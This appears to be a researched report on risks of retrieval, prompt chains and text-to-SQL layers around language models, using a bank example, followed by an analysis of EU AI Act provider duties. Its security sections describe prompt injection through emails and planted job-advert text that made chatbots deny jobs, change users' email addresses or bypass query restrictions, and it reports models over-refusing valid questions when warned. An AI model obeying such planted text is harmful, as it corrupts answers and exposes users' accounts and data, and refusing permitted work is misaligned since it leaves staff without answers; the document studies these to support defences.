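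Each attack passage also targeted only one question, and its writer knew both the right answer and the wrong one. Someone attacking a bank's assistant could do the same for a predictable question, such as which account number a supplier uses, but would find it much harder to corrupt the assistant's answers in general.

A collection can contain false statements even without an attacker, because staff mistype figures and forget to delete old policies. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) gave five models 700 multiple-choice questions with different sets of documents. One set was correct, and another gave a plausible wrong answer in the same authoritative style. A mixed collection combined correct documents with several kinds of defective ones, including some with typing errors or irrelevant filler. About 79% of the passages retrieved from it were defective.

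| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Mixed collection | False documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 95.0% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 82.4% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 91.3% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 81.6% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 74.7% | 27.2% |

With only false documents, every model did worse than with no documents, and Llama scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. With the mixed collection, three of the five models still did better than without documents. So even a poorly maintained collection can be better than none if the search also finds some correct passages.

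The gains from correct documents are unrealistically large, because Yang and colleagues made the documents from the test questions. The comparison between models is more informative. Without documents, Qwen answered more questions correctly than Opus, but it was far more likely to repeat false information from a document. Ranking the two by their accuracy without documents would therefore have put the more easily misled model first.

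### Documents the user should not see

Retrieval can expose private data even without an attacker. To build its index, the bank's software may need an account that can read everything, including personnel files and the records of other officers' customers. If the search doesn't check an officer's permissions, a question about branch managers' pay could bring a salary list into the prompt. The model has no independent information about those permissions, so it will probably use the list. Instructing the model to keep such documents secret is weak protection, for the same reason that prompt injection works.

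The rules that keep documents out of a prompt are software and can have bugs. Companies using Microsoft 365 can label emails as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing them. In early 2026 a code error let Copilot Chat use labelled emails from the Drafts and Sent Items folders anyway. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers first noticed the problem on 21 January and that Microsoft issued a notice on 3 February attributing it to the code.

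Microsoft said in a statement carried by the radio station WFMD that the user had written the emails. The error was therefore less serious than showing one employee another's mail. But it broke the companies' rule about which texts the AI could process, and no test of the model would have detected it.

### Defences and their costs

The best way to avoid showing users the wrong documents is to check their permissions before retrieval and search only the documents they may open. The check has to use current permissions, because an index built last month may still list someone as having access after they have changed jobs. This deliberately gives less complete answers to people with less access.

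Permission checks do not stop attacks like EchoLeak, because the recipient was entitled to read both the attacker's email and the private files. Copilot could properly retrieve both, and the harm came from putting them in the same prompt. The researchers who found EchoLeak, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, stressed that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

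David C therefore recommends limiting what the system can do, with safeguards that do not depend on a model's judgement. One rule, from an online discussion between two developers, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. While the bank's assistant reads a stranger's email, it should not be able to search loan records or send messages, or to query the database if it also writes SQL.

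The bank's email chain already does part of this. Only the first call reads the email, and it passes on just a company name, an amount and a purpose. A hidden instruction could still be passed on in the name or the purpose, since both are free text. The bank could prevent this by having code match the name against a company register and accept only purposes from a fixed list. The customer could still falsify the fields, but they could do that without a hidden instruction by lying in the email.

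This restriction makes the assistant less useful. An officer may want it to compare a customer's complaint with the customer's payment history, and for that it needs both the outside text and the private records. The bank could allow this and block every route by which the answer might leave, but it would need to test those blocks too. According to AIAIAI.FYI, a documented block on outgoing traffic failed in one of the 2026 Copilot attacks.

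Filters that look for malicious text are easier to add but less reliable. An attacker can phrase the same instruction in many ways, so David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases and against products that promise to "stop" prompt injection. False documents are even harder to filter because they may contain nothing unusual except the error. Korn cites an earlier test of seven defences against the same deceptive passages. Paraphrasing lowered the attack's success rate only from 88% to 83%, a filter for improbable wording had no effect, and a method called InstructRAG lowered the rate by 26 percentage points.

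Changing the system's design worked better in Korn's own tests, but it made answers slower. The median answer took 6.4 seconds with the basic system, 11.0 with the agent and 79.5 with the recursive system. The agent may be worth the extra few seconds for a bank worried mainly about outdated policies. But the agent still failed on more than 40% of the questions when faced with deliberate deception, and 63% of its wrong answers repeated the attacker's language about unreliable sources, compared with 34% for the basic system.

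Developers can also train models to prioritize the user's instructions over anything in a document. Models differ in resistance, as the competition's range of 0.5% to 8.5% shows, but those models date from 2025 or earlier and the rates may not hold for current ones. Hidden instructions still worked in a major product in autumn 2026, when Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaws.

Training a model to resist false documents is harder than training it to ignore hidden instructions. A model should never follow instructions in a retrieved passage, but it should usually rely on the information there, or retrieval has no purpose. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, attributes the success of hidden instructions to the extra weight that RAG systems usually give retrieved text. That same weight lets the bank's assistant follow this week's lending policy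 instead of what the model learned in training.

David C advises companies to assume that precautions cannot eliminate the risk of prompt injection, and to keep logs detailed enough to identify an attacker's failed attempts. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

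## How does turning questions into database queries go wrong?

A text-to-SQL system can return a wrong number that looks exactly like a right one. Suppose the bank's database has one table of customers and another of transactions. Customer A holds €100 and has made three transactions, while customer B holds €200 and has made one. An officer asks for the total balance of active customers, meaning those with at least one transaction. The right answer is €300, but the model might write this query:

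```sql
SELECT SUM(customers.balance)
FROM customers
JOIN transactions
  ON transactions.customer_id = customers.id;
```

The join pairs each customer with each of that customer's transactions, which produces four rows:

| Customer | Balance | Transaction |
|---|---|---|
| A | €100 | A's first |
| A | €100 | A's second |
| A | €100 | A's third |
| B | €200 | B's only one |

Adding up the balance column gives €500. The query is valid SQL, so the database returns the number without an error message, and the officer has no reason to doubt it. If customer *i* has balance *bᵢ* and *nᵢ* transactions, the query computes the first of these sums when the officer wanted the second:

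$$\sum_i n_i b_i \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \sum_{i:\,n_i \ge 1} b_i$$

One tempting repair is to add each distinct balance only once. That gives €300 here, but if B also held €100, it would return €100 instead of €200. A correct query first finds the customers with at least one transaction and then adds each customer's balance once:

```sql
SELECT SUM(balance)
FROM customers
WHERE id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM transactions);
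```

Most wrong queries seem to run without an error. In *AskWise* (2026), 276 queries by the model Doubao Lite ran but did not return an expected result, and only 11 failed to run. For GPT Sol, the counts were 177 and 6. Of 100 such mismatches examined, 28 used a different source table or join, and 27 used a different sum, count or other aggregation. Some mismatches were harmless, such as two columns in a different order. Whether others were errors depended on what the user wanted. For example, one query counted friends for all 16 students in a table, while the reference answers left out the two students with no recorded friendships.

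### Errors along the pipeline

The code first describes the database to the model. Company systems can contain millions of columns, according to Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL*. Many products therefore select the tables and columns that look relevant before asking the model for a query. A wrong selection corrupts every later step, as Zhu and Choi (2026) point out in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*.

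If the description of the database is out of date, the model may use a column that does not exist. The database then rejects the query, which makes the error visible. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), a study on Oracle databases, supplied the model with a live description and cut such errors from an estimated 469 to at most 6. But 174 queries still ran and returned the wrong result, with no error message to alert the user. An estimated 60–70% of these were wrong because they grouped or totalled the data at the wrong level.

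The model has to turn everyday words into exact query conditions. At a bank, "active" could mean a transaction at any time or one in the past 90 days, and the bank may have an official definition that the model never receives. Supplying the definition does not always help. Zhu and Choi examined 33 failures of a model they had trained and found that in eight, the model had ignored information in its prompt. In one case, the prompt defined "sodium-free" as a sodium value of 0, but the model counted every recipe with a value below 5.

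The database then checks that the query is valid and that the account has permission to run it, but it cannot check whether the query matches the officer's question.

In the last step, the model turns the query result into a sentence. It sees only the number 500, not the four rows behind it, so it has little chance of noticing the double counting. The summary can also add errors. For example, the default instructions in the LangChain toolkit tell the model to fetch only a limited number of rows unless the user asks for more, so a summary could present the first few overdue loans as the complete list. *Tursio Database Search* (2026) notes that the common benchmarks compare query results and do not assess the final written answer.

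### What the accuracy scores mean

BIRD is the most widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, with 12,751 pairs of questions and reference queries over 95 databases. Thinking Machines put the best score on BIRD's leaderboard at 82% in August 2026, up from just below 70% in 2024. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96%. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported about 73% for GPT-5.5 and 71% for Claude Opus 4.6, both general models, against 80% for a specialised Google system. According to Thinking Machines, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 can reach the mid-80s.

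Spider 2.0 uses larger business databases, and its queries can exceed 100 lines. Dave and colleagues recount that an agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 17% of the tasks in the original study. By May 2026, the top score on one version, Spider 2.0-Snow, was 90.3%, according to the leaderboard on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page. On the same leaderboard, scores for the same model differ widely between scaffolds. DeepSeek-R1 scored 10.6% with the benchmark's own agent, 54.8% with one called AutoLink and 63.8% with one called DSR-SQL. Claude 4 Sonnet ranged from 25.8% to 61.4% across three agents. Developers submit these results themselves, and some agents may include other trained components, so the scaffold's code may not explain the whole difference.

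*BIRD-INTERACT*, a successor to BIRD presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, contains 600 tasks with ambiguous requests and follow-up questions. The model can ask a simulated user for clarification. The tasks also include adding, changing and deleting records, where a wrong query can leave incorrect data in the database.

These scores mostly measure execution accuracy. The grader runs the model's query and a reference query on one test database and accepts the model's query if the results match. The faulty balance query would pass on any database where every active customer has exactly one transaction, but it would give wrong totals once a customer made a second transaction.

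Zhu and Choi found this kind of coincidence often. During a training run, they used a program that searches for small databases on which two queries give different results. On average, 32.8% of the queries that had passed the usual test were not equivalent to the reference query. One query averaged the prices of single items when the question asked for the average order, and it passed because every order by that customer contained only one item. The figure comes from one model in training, and some of the differences might never matter on real data, so it does not mean that a third of passing answers are wrong. But it suggests that the bank should test with awkward data, such as customers with several transactions or none.

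Grading also rejects useful answers. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) examined 930 queries that BIRD's rules counted as wrong. In 627 of them, the result contained the expected data plus at least one unnecessary column, which a human reader could usually ignore.

The reference answers are often wrong too. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had SQL experts review 498 BIRD examples and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries. They found errors in 52.8% of the BIRD examples and 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples. One question was about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query used a column that includes kindergarten. When the researchers corrected 100 BIRD examples and retested 16 systems, CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

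*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 37% of the answers in BIRD's development set are wrong, and 27% in the development set of the original Spider, the predecessor of Spider 2.0. Audits differ in what they count as an error, and published estimates range from 7% to over 50%. With 37% of the answers wrong, Zhou and colleagues could not reliably separate BIRD's top system from the next 20. The BIRD team's November 2025 clean-up left unchanged 47 of the 68 errors in the random sample from *SALUS*.

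A vendor's leaderboard position is weak evidence of how its product will do on a bank's records. According to *GROUND* (2026), the Spider and BIRD benchmarks do not focus on approved definitions, required filters or limits on who may read which rows.

Zhu and Choi reached 93.0% on a version of BIRD with corrected reference queries, which matches the human score. They retrained a model on carefully checked examples, so the result does not apply to a product with unchanged weights. The best open pipeline in their comparison, which used an unmodified GPT-5.2, scored 82.9%. In their own system, 69% of the remaining failures involved ambiguous questions.

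### Questions without a single right query

*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) calls a question ambiguous if at least two queries with different meanings answer it correctly, and unanswerable if no query does. "List recent courses" is ambiguous because "recent" could refer to different periods. A request for a department's administrative staff is unanswerable if the database holds only teachers and students.

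The ten models tested often failed to ask for clarification, treating about half of the ambiguous questions as if they were clear. They could mostly write the right query after a clarification. When a model asked and the simulated user gave a relevant reply, its accuracy came within 3 percentage points, on average, of its accuracy when given the intended meaning in advance.

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,800 valid questions and a flawed version of each. The flawed versions were ambiguous or contradictory, lacked necessary information, or asked for something the database could not provide. With ordinary instructions, the models detected 31.9% of the flaws on average. The next table shows how the results for four of the models changed when the prompt warned that a question might contain errors.

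| Model | Flaws noticed, no warning | Flaws noticed, with warning | Valid questions given a query, no warning | Valid questions given a query, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% | 67.3% | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.7% | 71.7% | 100.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.2% | 70.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.2% | 89.8% | 93.8% | 45.5% |

The warning's value depends on the model and on how many questions are flawed. Suppose officers ask 1,000 questions and 100 are flawed. With the warning, Gemini would detect about 71 of the flaws instead of 27 and refuse about 5 of the 900 valid questions. DeepSeek would detect about 90 instead of 42, but it would refuse about 490 valid questions instead of 56, and the officers would probably stop using it.

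A stronger prompt stated that the question did contain a flaw, even when the question was valid. With this prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote queries for only 35.2% of the valid questions, and the largest Qwen3.5 model for 0.4%. The models were largely following the prompt instead of checking the question against the database.

Other methods put the decision in a separate step. *LatentRefusal* (2026) uses signals inside the model to decide whether it should write any SQL, on the grounds that prompting a model to refuse can fail just when it is inventing things. A company that rents a model usually can't access those signals. *Query Carefully* (2025) doesn't need them. It gives the model explicit rules for when not to answer, with examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, and shows users the SQL as well as the result. On a biomedical database, adding unanswerable examples to the prompt did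 not make the model worse at answerable questions. Showing the SQL helps only users who can read it, and most loan officers probably can't.

### Attacks through the question or the data

Because a model receives instructions and data as one text, an outsider may be able to steer the query it writes. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues studied this in applications built with LangChain and a similar toolkit, LlamaIndex (*Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, 2025 software engineering conference paper). They built a job website whose chatbot could run any SQL command, and repeated each attack 20 times on GPT-3.5.

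With LangChain's default prompt, the chatbot carried out every harmful request, including one to delete a table. The researchers then added instructions that forbade changes to the database, and others that limited each user to their own records. A direct request to delete a table failed, but reworded attacks got past both restrictions every time. The attack on the second restriction worked by making a false claim about who was asking.

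An attacker could manipulate the chatbot without using it. Text planted in a job advert made the chatbot tell users that there were no jobs. This worked every time in the version that ran one query per question and 60% of the time in an agent that could run several. Another planted text made the agent replace a user's email address, which could let an attacker take over the account through password recovery.

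The same kinds of attack worked on the other models to the extent that those models could run the chatbot. The seven models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. All are now dated, and an early version of the paper, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, appeared in August 2023. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate, and newer models resist hidden instructions much better, as the 2026 competition with 13 models showed. A 100% success rate is therefore unlikely against a current product, but harmful queries are still possible.

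Two security analysts also attacked local copies of five open-source applications, each spending up to three hours per application, and found flaws in all five. In one application, Dataherald, code outside the model blocked every command that would change the database. This made attacks that needed to change records impossible, but the analysts could still manipulate the application's answers with planted text.

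Public reports of real attacks are rare. *Words Become SQL*, a follow-up magazine article by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), says that few reports describe customer databases destroyed in this way, and suggests that limited disclosure and the novelty of the systems are likely reasons. But it lists three entries in public vulnerability records, CVE-2024-36189, CVE-2024-8309 and CVE-2025-67509, as evidence that the weakness exists in widely used toolkits.

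### Why permissions work better than prompts

A harmful query needs no attacker. Suppose an officer asks the bank's assistant to mark customer B's loan as repaid, and the model forgets the condition that limits the change to customer B:

```sql
UPDATE loans SET status = 'repaid';
```

The harm depends on what the code does with this line.

| What the code does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Shows the line on a screen | The records stay the same, and a reader may spot the missing condition |
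| Runs it under a read-only account | The database refuses and returns an error |
| Runs it under an account that can change the table | The database marks every loan as repaid |

The model, its input and its output are identical in all three rows, so a safety test that examined only the text would give each row the same score.

An instruction such as "never change the database" can only make a harmful query less likely. If it reduced the rate to 1 in 10,000 and the assistant handled 2,000 questions a day, the bank could expect one harmful query every five days. An attacker can also search for wording that raises the rate. A database permission is a fixed rule that the database applies after the model has written the command, so the wording that led to the command has no influence on the rule.

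A read-only account blocks every attempt to change a record, whether it comes from an attack or a mistake, but preventing users from reading the wrong records requires a separate control. With row-level permissions, the database limits each query to the rows that the user may read, so an officer who requests all customers gets only their own. This works only if the login identifies the user. If all officers share one account through the assistant, the database cannot distinguish between them, even if the prompt includes the officer's name.

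Pedro and colleagues recommend giving the model the lowest privileges it needs, but they did not measure the effect of database permissions because they were testing additions to LangChain. They built four defences at that level:

| Defence | How it works | What it stopped in the tests | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query checking | Code blocks any command that is not a read | Attempts to change or delete data | 0.7 milliseconds per query |
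| Query rewriting | Code limits sensitive tables to the current user's rows | Reading other users' data | 1.87 milliseconds per query |
| Preloading | Code puts the user's own data in the prompt, so the model may need no query | Reading other users' data | Longer, dearer prompts; no time given |
| Model guard | A second model inspects the results before the first one receives them | Instructions planted in the data | About 0.43 seconds per check |

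The guard detected 99.55% of 1,120 malicious texts, missing about five, and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. Many of the malicious texts were machine-made variations on the analysts' attacks, and nobody had designed them to get past this guard. The researchers acknowledge that a targeted attack might succeed. Unlike the other controls, the guard is a language model, so it shares some of the weakness it is meant to protect against.

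Query checking and rewriting do not depend on a model's judgement, but they can have ordinary bugs. The follow-up article mentions cases in which people got around database tools that were supposed to be read-only. A code filter has to recognise every command that could change data, whereas a read-only account does not have permission to change data at all. If both are used, a bug in one does not by itself expose the records.

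Even with these controls, planted text can still distort an answer if the user is allowed to read the record that contains it. The controls also do nothing about the €500, because the officer was entitled to read every row and the query changed no data.

For figures that staff need often, Pedro and colleagues' advice to use parameterised queries would help with both problems. A database specialist writes and tests the query for the total balance of active customers once, and the model only selects it and fills in details such as the branch or date. The model can then no longer write a join that counts customer A three times, but it might still choose the wrong query, and the assistant can answer fewer kinds of question.

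## Does EU law treat these layers as a modification of the model?

EU law usually does not treat these layers as a modification of the model. The European Commission interprets the AI Act to mean that a company that builds prompt chains, retrieval or text-to-SQL around someone else's model almost never becomes the provider of that model. But this interpretation is not binding, and although the Commission's main test is how much a model has changed, the Commission does not define what counts as a change.

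Whether these layers count as a modification determines who owes the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The provider of such a model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as having systemic risk, must also test for large-scale dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's duties for AI systems are separate, and a company can owe those even if it owes none for the model.

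### The recitals and the guidelines

Recital 97 distinguishes models from systems and adds that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Recital 109 limits the resulting duties to the modification itself. A company could meet them by adding information about the change, "including new training data sources", to the existing documentation. Neither recital specifies how large a change must be to count as a modification.

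Recital 109 also leaves some doubt about who owes these duties. Hacker and Holweg write in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the duties could fall either on the original developer alone or on anyone who modifies the model. They prefer the second reading, partly because a developer often does not know that someone has fine-tuned its model.

The European Commission addressed the gap in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This test is paragraph 59 of the final text, but Endal and colleagues cite it as paragraph 62, its number in the July copy.

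Paragraph 60 adds the "indicative criterion" that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The wording is softer than in the Commission's April 2025 draft. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the final version no longer mentions legal presumptions.

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So far the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies. It expects to use formal powers when these are not enough, according to CADE Project's *European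 Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

### A third of the original computation

The Act measures computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The European Commission notes that training computation is typically proportional to the number of parameters, *N*, multiplied by the number of training examples, *D*. If a company retrains all the parameters of an existing model, *N* cancels out:

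$$\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{N \times D_{\text{new}}}{N \times D_{\text{original}}} = \frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

The company therefore meets the criterion only if it trains on more than a third as much data as the original developer did. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, the company would need more than 5 trillion. A bank that fine-tuned the model on 10 million tokens of its own letters would use one 500,000th of that amount, so the criterion excludes nearly all ordinary fine-tuning as well.

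Companies that rent a model usually do not know how much computation went into it. If they cannot estimate it either, the guidelines substitute fixed thresholds. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of the 10²⁵ operations above which the Act presumes a model to be among the most advanced:

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

For other general-purpose models, the fallback threshold is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. *General purpose AI models and EU AI Act*, by the testing company DEKRA, lists the fallback thresholds as 10²³ and 10²⁵, which are three times too high.

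Retrieval layers, prompt chains and text-to-SQL layers normally use no computation to train the model, so each has a score of zero. Running the model does use computation, but this doesn't count because it trains nothing. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations to process one token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴. A vendor would have to process about 17 billion such prompts to use 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

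Under the guidelines' annex, providers of models with systemic risk should, as a general rule, count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This could be read to include the trial runs a vendor uses to tune its prompts. But ten thousand runs of 10,000 tokens each on the same model would come to 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

The training compute used to modify the model is zero only if its weights are unchanged. Some retrieval products retrain the model to work with the search component, and the compute used for that retraining counts. A vendor that trains its own reranker has trained a separate network, which may or may not itself be a general-purpose model.

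### Does "modification" cover a layer at all?

The compute figure is only an indicator. If a retrieval layer can legally count as modifying a model, a vendor whose layer has a large enough effect on the model's capabilities could become a provider even if its compute figure is zero.

On a narrow reading, a company modifies a model only by changing the model itself. The guidelines support this reading. They treat integration separately from modification, and a company that integrates a model into a system may be the provider of the system while the developer remains the provider of the model. They explain the relative threshold by noting that modifications "typically involve training the model on some amount of additional data". They also suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor when it is unclear whether the developer or a customer has modified a model. A company that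 only rents access to a model does not control its weights.

The duties that follow from a modification also presuppose training. The copyright policy and the public summary cover the data used for the modification. A retrieval layer has documents but no training data, so a vendor would have nothing to put in the summary.

The European Commission's AI Office makes the same distinction in its 2026 FAQ. It explains that a company integrating a model already on the EU market may face duties under the Act's rules for systems. It describes an AI agent as typically a system containing at least one general-purpose model, even though agents can do far more than the model alone. In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS likewise describes modifiers as companies that adapt a model before integrating it into their own system.

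On a broad reading, whether a change counts as a modification depends on its effect. The word "typically" allows for modifications without training, and a footnote in the guidelines calls fine-tuning "one way" of modifying a model. The guidelines also borrow from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. A scaffold can change performance, as the harnesses in the theory-of-mind experiments did.

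The narrow reading fits the text better. The test requires first that someone modify the model, and then that the modification change the model significantly. In those experiments, the model and the code together produced the higher scores, and the model performs as it did before when the harness is removed.

The broad reading would also have odd consequences. Under the guidelines, anyone who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model is presumed to have a systemic-risk model too. A small vendor with an unusually effective scaffold would have to notify the Commission, run safety evaluations, and protect weights it has never held. The Commission expects few modifiers to become providers at present, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that could cover any company whose scaffold is effective enough.

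The European Commission's summaries of its guidelines differ on when a modifier becomes a provider. One Commission FAQ says this happens "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when the modifier uses more than a third of the original computation. This makes the one-third figure a requirement, which no layer could ever meet. The AI Office's 2026 FAQ returns to the guidelines' wording, in which the test is significant change and the one-third figure is an indicator of it. A vendor that leaves the weights unchanged does not become a provider under the first version, and very probably does not under the second.

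### Model duties without any modification

A company can become a model's provider without changing the model. Suppose a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, including as part of other companies' products. If a vendor then builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, the vendor counts as the model's provider under the guidelines. A vendor therefore has to check the model's licence for such an exclusion before relying on the fact that it left the weights unchanged.

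Whether branding makes a company the provider of a model is more contested. The Act makes a company responsible for an existing high-risk system if the company puts its own name on it. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same rule to models by analogy, because people's trust in a company extends to products that carry its name. In their example, a firm that offers its staff a system based on GPT-4 becomes the provider of the model if it calls the system "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it calls it "UnicornGPT".

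The analogy is open to doubt. The Act defines the provider of a general-purpose model as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A company that only renames a rented model has neither developed it nor had it developed. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that adds prompts and retrieval to GPT-4 and sells the result under its own brand. The company concluded that the branding did not make it a model provider. A neutral name for the bank's assistant is still an easy precaution.

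### Tools and autonomy

Another part of the Act does cover what surrounds a model. The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to (point (e)). In its 2026 FAQ, the Commission writes that such factors "can be decisive".

A hypothetical model is trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the amount that triggers the presumption. It performs well below the leading models by itself, but matches them when it can use a search engine and run code. The Commission could take its performance with these tools into account and designate the model. The developer would then owe the additional duties, but the companies that had connected the tools would not, unless they had become providers of the model for some other reason.

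Annex XIII is good evidence that, in EU law, tools can change the risk of a model with fixed weights, and supporters of the broad reading could cite it. But it concerns how the Commission classifies models, and it does not make anyone who attaches a tool a provider. It suggests instead that the developer is expected to anticipate the tools that customers are likely to add. The guidelines advise a developer that contests its model's classification to report the tool use it expects. The duty to manage systemic risk also includes considering how the model may act as an agent.

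What the original developer can foresee explains much of this arrangement. The European Commission places systemic-risk duties on those who retrain a model on a large scale because, it says, the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how the retraining will change the risk. Developers can foresee that customers will add search and database access, since many developers advertise these uses, but not what a particular bank keeps in its files or which permissions it gives a database account.

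### Unique AI's position

Unique AI, a Swiss supplier of AI software to banks, considers its duties unaffected. It sells a platform for building agents that help with investment research, due diligence and customer identity checks. According to Endal and colleagues, it obtained a legal opinion from the law firm WalderWyss and assessed its own compliance in June 2024, a year before the guidelines appeared.

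Unique AI builds on commercial products such as OpenAI's models and Microsoft Azure. It argues that it adds functions through prompt chaining, RAG and prompt-to-SQL (text-to-SQL) without changing the language model. It does not train models on clients' data and excludes high-risk uses. It therefore does not regard itself as a modifier, and it leaves the duties for general-purpose models to their suppliers.

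This position is sound under the Commission's current reading of the model rules. Leaving the weights unchanged and not training on client data both bear directly on whether Unique AI has modified a model. Excluding high-risk uses is irrelevant to that question, though it matters for the separate rules on systems.

Unique AI also classifies itself, for most of its clients, as a distributor of AI systems and not as their provider. The fact that the model's weights are unchanged cannot justify this, because a company becomes the provider of an AI system by building one around a model. The IT company with the GPT-4 product made nearly the same technical changes as Unique AI, and Endal and colleagues classify it as a downstream provider.

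Endal and colleagues describe two approaches a company can take until the law is clearer. A cautious company treats every adaptation as a possible trigger and documents it, even if no rule requires this. A more pragmatic company assumes it has model duties only if it clearly alters the model's behaviour, generality or risk, or crosses the compute threshold. The pragmatic approach costs less, but the company may have to defend its judgement later. The IT company chose the cautious approach because its developers needed most of the documentation anyway.

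### Hacker and Holweg's test

The compute criterion is easy to apply but does not measure the effect of a layer. In response to the draft guidelines, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding a second check called consequence scanning, in which the company assesses what could go wrong because of its change and how serious the results would be. They take the idea from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A company would become a provider if either check was positive.

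Retrieval from an ordinary corporate archive would normally pass the scan, but retrieval from a nuclear oversight agency's files would probably fail because a mistake or leak there could help someone cause a catastrophe. Neither uses any training computation, so only the scan distinguishes them.

Hacker and Holweg give the example of a system that retrieves instructions for maintaining heavy machinery. If the documents are out of date, a worker could follow a wrong instruction and die. A scan would identify this danger, but they do not think the danger should make the company a model provider, because the fault lies in the choice of documents and not in the language model. The evaluations that the Act requires for systemic-risk models would often compare the system's answers with its database, so they would score an outdated answer as correct. Hacker and Holweg rely on liability law and the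 Act's rules for high-risk systems to give companies a reason to use the right documents.

They would therefore treat a company as a model provider only if its use of retrieval could have catastrophic results, such as nuclear, biological or chemical harm. They add that such systems will probably count as high-risk anyway. The test would impose a model provider's duties in very few retrieval cases, and in most of those the company would already face strict duties for the system.

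A new system prompt is likewise not normally a substantial modification. However, someone who instructs the model to produce hate speech or deceive users could become a provider. The same applies to someone who customises a chatbot with a prompt chain designed to draw out harmful answers.

Under the test, a modification also remains insubstantial if it improves the model's behaviour on several risks and worsens it on only one, provided that the risks it improves matter most for the intended use. If retrieval made the bank's answers about lending more accurate but weakened the model's refusals of questions about malware, the change could count as insubstantial in an internal assistant, though it might not in a public chatbot.

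By the same reasoning, adding a text-to-SQL layer would not give the bank the duties of a model provider. A query that marked every loan as repaid would be costly, but the cause would be the database account's permission to change records, and the damage would fall well short of a catastrophe.

The test's legal basis is weaker than its reasoning. The Act's rule on substantial modification covers high-risk systems, and Hacker and Holweg extend it to models by analogy. Endal and colleagues consider it an open question whether the rule can be extended this way. Hacker and Holweg also write that a substantial modification generally requires a change to the model's weights, so the nuclear archive is an exception to their own principle.

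Scanning documents by subject could also miss effects on the model's answers. In the 2025 experiment with eleven models and Wikipedia, the models gave most of their unsafe answers after receiving harmless documents. A company that scanned such a collection for dangerous topics might find little, and would discover the weakened refusals only by testing the assembled system.

### Cheap changes and wider duties

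Critics of the compute criterion have a strong case even when the model itself is changed. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which a small amount of fine-tuning made a model behave badly in ways its trainers had not intended. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, add two techniques that the criterion may miss, knowledge editing, which alters particular facts stored in a model, and activation steering, which shifts the signals inside it as it runs. Both can change behaviour substantially with almost no computation.

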